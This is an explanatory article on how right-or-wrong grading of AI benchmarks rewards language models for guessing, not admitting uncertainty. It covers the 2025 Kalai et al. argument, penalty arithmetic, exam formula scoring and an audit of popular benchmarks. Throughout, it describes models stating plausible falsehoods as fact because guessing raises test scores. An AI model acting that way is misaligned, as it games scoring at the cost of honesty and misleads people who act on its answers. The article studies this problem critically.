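# Grading that rewards AI models for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty

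## Guessing, abstaining and how tests of AI models are scored

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes present plausible but false statements as fact. These statements are called *hallucinations*. A reply that declines to give a specific answer, such as "I don't know", is an *abstention*. Someone who needs a drug dose or a court ruling would nearly always rather get an abstention than a hallucination. Developers have worked on reducing hallucinations for years, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, still lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems.

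The way tests are scored may be part of the reason language models guess instead of admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that under such grading a guess always has a better expected score than an abstention, and that developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore train them to guess.

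"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the example of its first author's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model of the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama also each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct year.

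Definitions of hallucination differ. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count only confident errors as hallucinations and treat a mistake offered with a suitable "I'm not sure, but" as a hypothesis. Most graders mark hedged and confident wrong answers the same way, so a test's error rate is only an estimate of the hallucination rate by this definition. It is usually a decent estimate on short factual questions.

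### How a model learns

Developers build a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, none of which is labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, explains the effect by comparison with photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs given enough labelled pictures, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling does follow patterns, so a model soon gets it right. It can't work out an obscure person's birthday in the same way, but a model that has learned only what text tends to look like will still put a date where a date belongs. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors arise at this stage even if the training text contains none.

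*Post-training is* all the training that comes after pretraining. In some of it, raters compare replies, developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply the raters would prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Some of it uses graded tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programs that must pass a set of checks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and more data, but gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Grading also begins in post-training, since a model gets no marks for being right during pretraining.

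### Benchmarks, leaderboards and the birthday guess

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the replies. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool, useful when an organisation is short of time, expertise or money. A *leaderboard* ranks models by their results on the same benchmarks or, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes, by the votes of users who compare two anonymous replies. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks when it closed to new entries in March 2025.

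Tests of AI models usually use *binary grading*, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including abstentions. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, examined four of the best-known benchmarks and found that none gives any credit for declining to answer. The four were MMLU and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice, HumanEval, which tests programming, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of scoring schemes across 31 models, criticizes binary grading because it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge.

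Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 questions about birthdays that a model never learned. If the model answers "I don't know" every time, it scores zero. If it names a random date each time, it will be right about once in 365 tries, so it can expect between two and three points and about 997 false answers. Binary grading therefore ranks the guesser higher. Partial knowledge increases the benefit of guessing. A model with good grounds for placing each birthday in autumn could pick from about 91 dates and expect about eleven points, while the honest answer "sometime in autumn" would score zero if the grader requires a date.

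### When an answer is worth the risk

A grader can remove this advantage by charging for mistakes, as some school exams do. The general three-way rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and minus *k* for a wrong answer, where *k* is the *error penalty*. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*k*) = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

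Abstaining scores exactly 0, so answering is better when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which rearranges to *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). The quantity on the right is the *break-even confidence*, *t*. Turned round, the penalty that produces a chosen break-even confidence is

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1, so the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones (the *net score*). For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, and for *t* = 0.9 it is 9. A penalty of *k* means that *k* right answers offset one wrong one. At a penalty of 9, for example, a model that gets nine answers right and the tenth wrong scores zero. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4, which gives a break-even of 0.8. Binary grading has no penalty (*k* = 0), so the break-even is also 0 and any chance of being right justifies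 an answer.

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. Its own formula gives 3, the figure that Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses in reproducing the wording. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even at two thirds.)

Some graders prefer a scale without negative numbers: 1 for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention, 0 for a wrong answer. Now answering has an expected score of *p* and abstaining a certain *t*, so the model should again answer when *p* > *t*. The two scales are in fact one scale with different units. Take the scores for *t* = 0.75, which are 1, 0 and −3, multiply each by 0.25 and add 0.75, and the result is 1, 0.75 and 0. In general one multiplies by 1 − *t* and adds *t*. Ravikumar, who traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, points out that such a rescaling never alters a ranking, and that any three sensible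 marks reduce to a single number, the break-even confidence:

*t* = (abstention mark − wrong mark) / (correct mark − wrong mark).

However, the size of the gap between two models depends on the units. At *t* = 0.9, Moon found that one method of deciding when to answer beat another by 0.063 on the penalty scale and by 0.006 on the other scale.

### Confidence, calibration and coverage

All this assumes that something in or around the model supplies *p*. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three ways to measure a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, the figure it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and its behaviour, such as hedging or declining. These measures can disagree. For any of them, *calibration* is how closely confidence matches results. In a well-calibrated model,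 about 70% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are right. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the model attempts.

Take an imaginary model facing 100 questions. It has a confidence of 0.9 on 40 of them and would get 36 right. It has a confidence of 0.6 on another 30, with 18 right, and of 0.2 on the last 30, with 6 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its score depends on where it stops answering:

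| Questions it answers | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Binary grading | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| Confidence 0.6 and above | 70% | 54 | 16 | 54 | 38 | 6 | −90 |
| Confidence 0.9 only | 40% | 36 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under binary grading, a model scores best by answering every question. With a penalty of 1, it does best to skip the questions it is least certain about, and with a penalty of 3, to answer only those it is most certain about. At a penalty of 9, the break-even confidence equals the model's highest confidence, so answering those 40 questions scores the same on average as abstaining. No row scores best in every column, and a model can't determine which column applies unless it is given the break-even confidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore want that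 confidence written into each question (a *stated threshold*, or in the 2026 literature an "open rubric").

A perfectly calibrated model can still be bad at choosing when to abstain. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Under binary grading it would score 60 points, the same as the model in the table, which is also perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so with a penalty of 3 the best it could do is abstain on every question and score 0, while the model in the table would score 24. Real models fall somewhere between these two. In a simulation that Yona and colleagues fitted to published results, a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce the error rate to 5%. Developers have a commercial reason to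 dislike this trade-off, however benchmarks are scored.

Developers also rarely publish figures showing how well their models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration.

### The claim in three steps

The argument that grading causes hallucination joins three separate statements:

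1. The score favours guessing. On the tests that people pay attention to, a model that guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.
2. The score influences training. Developers choose data, rewards or finished models with an eye to raising it.
3. Training therefore produces hallucination. Models come out of it guessing more than they would have done under different grading.

Each needs its own evidence, and it would be quite consistent to accept the first two and doubt the last.

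Binary grading favours guessing because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. How many influential tests grade this way needs checking, as does how much a guess gains, which varies a lot. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average, about ninety times as much as a blind guess at someone's birthday. On short factual questions, most of the gain must come from answers that a model partly knows.

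The influence on training is harder to establish, since marking a finished model changes nothing inside it. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and locates the trouble in the motives that scoreboards give to developers. Ravikumar separates two routes. A benchmark may double as training material, as when developers reward a model for correct GSM8K answers and give it nothing for anything else. Or it may only help to decide which models get released and noticed. *Who Defines "Best"?*, *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026)

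A paper on how leaderboards rank models repeats the phrase "AI as a sport" to describe a research culture in which beating the benchmark becomes the goal. This is evidence about the culture, but it doesn't show what any particular laboratory rewarded in a particular training run.

Counting a finished model's false answers cannot show whether post-training produces hallucination, because pretraining alone accounts for some of them. The useful comparisons are between the same model before and after post-training, or between copies that differ only in the reward used to train them. Ravikumar relies on experiments by Yin and colleagues (2026), who found that rewarding models for correct answers to GSM8K problems made them more likely to call on software tools that were not available, although the training involved no tools. This fits the claim that training produces hallucination, but the same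 rise appeared when the experimenters switched on step-by-step reasoning through the prompt, with no further training, so the reward cannot be the whole cause. Yona and colleagues suspect that models often lack the information to distinguish their true answers from their false ones. If they are right, a model trained under a harsher grading rule would make fewer false statements largely by withholding answers, including ones it would have got right.

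## School exams that deduct points for wrong answers

Examiners had to deal with students guessing long before anyone tested a language model. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones, and they note that most exams reward this. They list as exceptions the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE and the AMC competitions of the Mathematical Association of America, which deduct points for wrong answers or give some credit for blanks. The American SAT, AP and GRE exams used to do so.

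As early as 1966, Massengill and Shuford worked out the best strategy for a test-taker under six scoring procedures in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*.

### The correction for guessing

The traditional remedy is a deduction that depends on the number of options. If a question has *n* options, the examiner gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a blank, and deducts 1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong answer. A blind guess is right with probability 1/*n* and wrong with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, so its expected score is

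1/*n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* × 1/(*n* − 1) = 1/*n* − 1/*n* = 0.

Examiners call this the *correction for guessing*, or *formula scoring*. Their name for binary grading is *rights-only scoring*.

The correction estimates how many answers a student knows. Suppose a test has 100 questions with five options each, and a student knows 60 answers and guesses blindly at the other 40. On average, 8 guesses are right and 32 are wrong. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer lowers the score from 68 to 60, which is what a student who knew the same 60 answers and left the rest blank would get.

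This works only if students either know an answer or have no idea. Often they can rule out an option or two, and then a guess is worth something. The SAT, the best-known American college admission test, used the correction until 2016. It had five options and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. A student who could rule out one option had a chance of 1/4 of guessing right among the other four, so the guess was worth 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of a point. The gain grows as the student rules out more:

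| Options still in play | Chance of guessing right | Expected score, old SAT rule | Expected score, no deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | +1/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | +1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | +3/8 | 1/2 |

In AI testing terms, the correction sets the break-even confidence at 1/*n*, the chance of a blind guess being right. A student who can do better than a blind guess should therefore answer. Students and newspapers called the SAT rule a "guessing penalty", but *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2014) points out that an examiner sees only right and wrong answers and can't tell a lucky guess from a reasoned answer. The old SAT deducted points for errors, but too few to make an informed guess a bad bet.

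Budescu and Bar-Hillel made the same point formally in *To Guess or Not to Guess*. Tests with formula scoring usually come with instructions that discourage guessing. Yet they showed that for a rational test-taker who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank. A student who follows the instructions can therefore score lower than an equally knowledgeable student who ignores them.

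### The Indian rule

India's largest entrance exams deduct even less for a wrong answer. NEET, the medical college exam run by the National Testing Agency (NTA), has 180 questions with four options each, according to the NTA's *Information Bulletin NEET (UG)-2026* (2026). A right answer earns four marks and a wrong one loses one, according to NDTV's *NEET UG 2026 Re-Exam NTA Shares Marking Scheme*. JEE Main, the first stage of the exam for engineering colleges, uses the same marks and will keep them in 2027, according to Careers360's *JEE Main 2027 Marking Scheme Explained by NTA* (2026).

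Deducting one mark on a four-mark question is proportionally the same penalty as the old SAT's quarter of a point. But the Indian questions have four options where the SAT had five, so a candidate who knows nothing has the same odds as an SAT candidate who had ruled out one option (the second row of the table). A blind guess earns 4 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = +0.25 marks on average, so guessing blindly on the whole NEET paper would earn an average of 45 marks out of 720. The agency would have to deduct one and a third marks per wrong answer to bring that average down to zero.

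The gain is small and uncertain, however. A blind guess loses a mark three times out of four. A candidate who guesses on 20 questions gains five marks on average, but has about a 23% chance of scoring lower than if they had left all 20 blank. When a few marks can decide a college place, a cautious candidate might reasonably skip such questions.

JEE Main also has questions without options, on which candidates type in a whole number. NDTV's *Joint Entrance Examination Mains 2026* gives the same marking for these: four marks, zero or minus one. The break-even confidence is still 20%, but a blind guess is almost certain to be wrong and loses close to a full mark on average. The deduction therefore easily deters blind guessing on these questions, though it fails to do so on the multiple-choice ones.

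### Why the SAT and AP exams dropped the deduction

The College Board has stopped deducting points for wrong answers on the SAT and on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take for college credit. The AP exams changed first, in May 2011. Before then, a wrong answer lost a third of a point on questions with four options and a quarter of a point on those with five, according to College Explorations (2010), a blog that published the College Board's memo to schools before the official announcement.

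In its announcement, reproduced in Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, the College Board said it needed more versions of each exam as AP spread around the world, and that rights-only scoring made it simpler to keep the versions comparable in difficulty. This reason had little to do with guessing, and the College Board described formula scoring and rights-only scoring as equally valid. A College Board representative gave the same reason in Nicholson's (2010) *College Board changes scoring of AP exams*, and added that the exams would become neither easier nor harder, because the College Board sets the points needed for each grade by how well students do.

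The SAT followed in March 2016. This time the College Board's reasons did concern guessing. In its *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015), it said it wanted students to give their best answer to every question "without fear of being penalized for making their best effort", to remove test-taking strategies unrelated to the skills being measured, and to help students use their time well. The redesign also cut the number of options from five to four, because the College Board's research had found that the fifth added little. Together, the two changes raised the average value of a blind guess from zero to a quarter of a point.

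The College Board thus moved to the grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for hallucinations, and it had good reasons to do so for an exam. If every student answers every question, willingness to guess doesn't affect anyone's score. A wrong exam answer also misleads no one, whereas someone may act on a chatbot's wrong answer.

### How people respond to a deduction

Experiments with human test-takers support the College Board's worry that scores reflect more than knowledge when wrong answers lose points. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave practice questions from the SAT II history tests to 406 men and women in the Boston area and varied whether wrong answers were penalized. Every participant answered every question when there was no penalty. When there was one, some left blanks, and women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although Baldiga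 found no difference between them in knowledge of the material or in confidence. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap. Varying how strongly the session felt like a test of ability did not change the gap.

Participants who skipped questions also did significantly worse than others with the same knowledge. So some people skip questions even when they could expect to gain points by answering.

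*Shut Up And Guess*, an essay, describes a student called Larry who refuses on moral grounds to guess on a test with a penalty, though the odds are in his favour, and then guesses freely on a later test without one. By the essay's calculation, someone who guessed at thirty questions under the first test's rule would lose points overall only about 2% of the time. The essay suggests that Larry's principle may have hidden a fear of losing points. This is one anecdote, but it fits Baldiga's laboratory result.

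Larger studies show a similar gap between men and women, though not everywhere. Chile's national college entry exam used to penalise wrong answers. Removing the penalty reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions, according to *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020). It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Because the candidates were competing for university places, this is good evidence that a penalty affects results when the stakes are real.

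The gap between girls and boys can also appear when wrong answers lose no points. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a wrong answer always scored 0. A blank also scored 0 on half of the questions and earned a point on the other half. Girls left significantly more blanks than boys when a blank earned a point.

Other studies found no such disadvantage. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, ran an experiment in the final exam of a microeconomics course with more than 500 students at a Spanish university. In each paper, they randomly chose some questions to carry penalties. Women did better than men on both sets of questions, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion changed which questions students answered but not their overall scores. *Gender differences in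 leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that on the Turkish college admission test, women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others, and that the gap reversed in literature. Students' opinions of their own ability explained part of the pattern. In most of these studies, the number of blanks depends on something besides knowledge, though women do not leave more blanks in every exam.

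People also respond to how a scoring rule is presented. In three experiments described in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, participants considered hypothetical tests and said how certain they would need to be before answering. The certainty they required depended on whether the rule was framed as a deduction for errors or an equivalent credit for blanks, though a calculating test-taker would treat the two alike.

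Some examiners have tried to measure partial knowledge directly. In *elimination testing*, students mark the options they can rule out, so they can respond even when they can't settle on one answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that the share of students who left at least one blank was 28.3% lower on average than under a deduction for wrong answers, though average grades did not rise. Another method lets people spread their answer over several options according to how sure they are. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, reported on a study in which women outscored men when they could answer this way and had money at stake.

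### From students to language models

The same arithmetic applies to models, but the correction for guessing would do little about hallucinations. The deduction shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. On a question about someone's birthday, with 365 possible answers, it would be 1/364 of a point. A random guess would gain nothing on average, but a model that was only 2% sure of a date would still gain by stating it. The old SAT's deduction of a quarter of a point would be stricter, with a break-even confidence of 20%, but a well-calibrated model answering at that confidence would still make four false statements for every true one. A penalty meant to protect people from false answers has to depend on how much harm those answers do, not on the number of options.

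Baldiga's results and the Chilean ones suggest that if wrong answers lose points, models with equal knowledge will score differently depending on how readily they answer. This is a flaw in a college admission test, where it may keep out a capable but cautious student, but it is useful in testing a chatbot, because people who rely on its answers need it to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong.

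Two differences between students and models also weaken the comparison. A student can read the rule at the top of the paper and change tactics, whereas a model's habit of answering may come from training that ended months earlier, and most benchmarks don't mention a penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues add that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while language models are "always in 'test-taking' mode". This is a little overstated, because developers also train models on raters' preferences, which don't have to follow an exam's marking scheme.

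The other difference is that students usually know when they are guessing. The student in the SAT example knows that she has ruled out one option and is choosing among four. If Yona and colleagues are right that models often lack this self-knowledge, a deduction alone won't help them choose which questions to skip.

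## The 2025 argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues released "Why Language Models Hallucinate" on 4 September 2025. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, worked at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a later version on 22 April 2026. Ravikumar lists that version under the title "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations".

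"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first proves that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. It then argues that developers could train most of these errors away, but that the tests they care about give them a reason not to. The proof doesn't depend on grading, so a reader can accept it and still doubt the argument about tests.

### Why pretrained models make errors

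It is hard to prove that every model will make errors, because one that answers every question with "I don't know" is never wrong. Kalai and colleagues get around this by comparing writing with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. For example, the task might be to sort statements about birthdays into true and false. Half the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones.

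Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it assigns a probability to every statement it could write. Let |*V*| be the number of valid statements and |*E*| the number of plausible false ones. The sorter accepts a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. The *misclassification rate* is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly. The *error rate* is the share of the model's own writing that is false. The authors prove that

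error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *δ* measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. It is the difference between the share of the training text that the sorter would accept and the share of the model's own writing that it would accept.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a sorter can make, one of which is accepting a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile, but the model writes each accepted statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Accepted false statements therefore make up at least twice as large a share of the model's writing as of the pile.

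The sorter can also reject a true statement. Suppose it rejects 30% of the training text. True statements fill half the pile, so these mistakes make up 15% of it. By the definition of *δ*, the sorter must also reject at least 30% − *δ* of the model's own writing. Rejected true statements make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's writing, because there are at most |*V*| of them and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the rejected writing is false, and it makes up at least 30% − *δ* − |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's writing, where the 30% is twice the sorter's 15% error. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the formula.

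The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. For a yes-or-no question the ratio is 1 and the bound is useless, so the paper gives a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

*δ* should also be small after pretraining, because pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability to the text that people actually wrote. If the sorter would accept 70% of the model's writing but only 60% of the training text, scaling down the probability of all accepted statements would fit the text better, so training would tend to close the gap. A small *δ* is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a *δ* of zero without knowing anything.

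To illustrate the terms, suppose that two models have never seen the birthdays they are asked about, and that people who write about a birthday always give the date. One model names a random date each time, and the other always writes "I don't know". For each person, "I don't know" and the correct date both count as valid replies, and the other 364 dates are false.

| Model | 2 × misclassification rate | Ratio of valid to false | *δ* | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
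|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a random date | 100% | 0.5% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always writes "I don't know" | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | None | 0% |

Both are equally bad at sorting valid answers from invalid ones, because neither gives the true date a probability above 1/364. The guesser is subject to the bound, and the abstainer avoids it only because its writing looks nothing like what people write. Santosh Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a short talk in December 2025, summed up the theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate", then immediately added an exception for a model that always says "I don't know".

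### Facts that appear only once

The misclassification rate depends on the kind of fact. Some errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task, and a better model can fix them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and got 1. But reasoning can't reveal a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data.

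For such facts, the paper estimates the error rate with Alan Turing's method for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday comes up only once. The *singleton rate* is then 20%, and by Turing's estimate, the chance that the next mention will concern someone new is also about 20%. A model can't know these new people's birthdays. If it goes on imitating the text, it will give dates for them anyway, and nearly all will be wrong.

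According to the paper, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The facts it gets wrong need not be the ones it saw once. The paper also describes a simple learner that memorises every birthday it has seen, even those it saw only once, and names a random date for everyone else. Its error rate is very close to the singleton rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once), so this lower bound on errors can't be raised much.

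The full bound has corrections too. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The term with *N* matters for small samples. With a million examples it is almost 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, before subtracting *δ*. With 100 million examples the guarantee rises to about 18%.

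The theorem assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, that each has one correct answer, and that nothing else in the text hints at that answer. Chatbot users may ask about obscure people more or less often than writers mention them, which would change the error rate. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a model can pick up. The authors therefore treat their bounds as minimums. Two of them proved an earlier version in 2024 that did not include questions or "I don't know" replies.

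### Inevitable only for base models

Several researchers have argued that language models will always hallucinate, but Kalai and colleagues accept this only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It would never hallucinate if it answered the questions in its database, did sums, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

The theorem allows for both this program and the abstainer in the table. A model can avoid errors if its *δ* is large, which means it no longer imitates its training text. Pretraining lowers *δ*, but post-training has other objectives and can raise it. Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

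A theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024), which Ravikumar describes, supports a similar conclusion. They proved that any system that always answers and reasons consistently, in a formal sense, must be wrong infinitely often on some kinds of problem, including some in basic arithmetic. The system can avoid this only by working out when to say "I don't know". In both results, errors are unavoidable only for a system that doesn't abstain when it should.

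The database program is reliable because it answers very few questions. It shows that a model without hallucinations is possible, but not that such a model can answer as many questions as people want answered.

### Why abstaining never earns the best score

The argument about tests rests on a result called Observation 1. Under binary grading, abstaining never earns the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

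Suppose a question has a finite number of possible replies and the grader accepts at least one that is not an abstention. The test-taker doesn't know which, but has some idea of how likely each one is to be right. The probabilities for the non-abstaining replies must add up to at least 1, because at least one of those replies is certain to be right. So at least one of them has a probability above zero, and giving that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero.

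The proof needs three assumptions:

- The grader gives 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions. Any error penalty breaks the proof.
- The question has a specific right answer. Some tests include questions that don't. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct option is often that there is not enough information to tell.
- The test-taker knows the marking scheme and wants only the highest expected score.

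The last assumption is the problem, because a language model gives the replies its training has made likely, without working out its expected score. Observation 1 identifies the best strategy for taking a test, but it can't show that training moves a model towards that strategy.

The proof also does not show how much guessing raises the expected score. Random code has practically no chance of fixing a software fault, so on programming tests binary grading mainly favours attempts that have some chance of success.

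Right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a model has a search engine. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining.

### Ten popular benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, the authors looked at ten benchmarks that developers and the press pay attention to. Eight came from two leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM Capabilities, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

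| Benchmark | What it tests | How graders mark it | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Programs check each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | A language model compares answers | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | A language model gives 1 to 10 | Partial |
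| BBH | 23 difficult tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | A language model compares answers | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | The code must pass tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice, or a language model compares answers | None |

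Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. WildBench is the exception, but the authors think its marking guide may score "I don't know" lower than a reply that contains factual errors.

The sample is small and the authors chose it, but they do show that these tests matter. Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* covered six of the ten tests.

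But nine out of ten probably overstates the problem, because not every test gives a model the chance to hallucinate. IFEval, for example, might ask for a summary of more than 300 words without commas. That request involves no fact to be unsure of, and a model that declined it would have failed the task. The argument applies best to tests of knowledge, such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where a model can earn points by guessing but makes a false statement when it guesses wrong.

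### Which tests credit abstention in late 2026

Of the two leaderboards behind eight of these benchmarks, the Open LLM Leaderboard had closed to new entries before the paper came out, and HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles the Intelligence Index, a ranking still in use, from nine tests. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which was current in late November 2026. Of the ten audited benchmarks, only Humanity's Last Exam remains in the index, as a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Graders still mark each answer right or wrong. Artificial Analysis also runs IFBench, another test of following instructions, and marks it pass or fail, but doesn't include it in the index.

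One test in the index, AA-Omniscience, treats abstentions differently from errors. It measures factual knowledge and makes up 15% of the index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. So about a twentieth of the index gives a model any credit for abstaining instead of answering wrongly.

Some of the other tests in the suite punish serious mistakes. In AutomationBench-AA, which has models carry out office tasks in simulated software, breaking a safety rule reduces the score for the task to zero. A significant hallucination does the same in a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs outside the index. Under these rules, a model can lose credit it would otherwise have earned, but it never scores below a model that did nothing, so the break-even confidence for attempting the task is still 0.

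In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, a model can call a tool to give up on a task. The test's instructions allow this only when the task is truly impossible, and not "to escape difficulty".

Developers also still publish results on the old tests. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, the public description of an open-weight model, gives single scores of 86.2 on MMLU-Pro, 86.3 on GPQA Diamond and 28.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. These scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

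Test-makers have replaced older benchmarks, but often for reasons unrelated to guessing. When Artificial Analysis overhauled its index for version 4.0, VentureBeat reported that the leading models had become too good for the old tests to distinguish them. Ravikumar, writing in September 2026, names AA-Omniscience and FACTS, a leaderboard for factual accuracy, as the working examples of scoring that accounts for abstention.

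### Changing the main tests or adding new ones

Researchers had been building hallucination tests for years before the paper appeared, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more won't help much while the main tests stay as they are. They contrast hallucination with a smaller fault, some chatbots' habit of starting replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with one extra test because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's score on any other test, whereas guessing less lowers it on almost all of them.

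Suppose a developer averages a model's scores on ten binary tests of 100 questions each. On each test, the model is unsure about 20 questions and would get 30% of them right by guessing, so guessing gains it 6 points a test, or 60 in all. The developer then adds an eleventh test of the same kind, except that it deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. Guessing there produces 6 right answers and 14 wrong ones, a loss of 8 points. Across all eleven tests, a model that guesses still scores 52 points more than one that leaves those questions unanswered.

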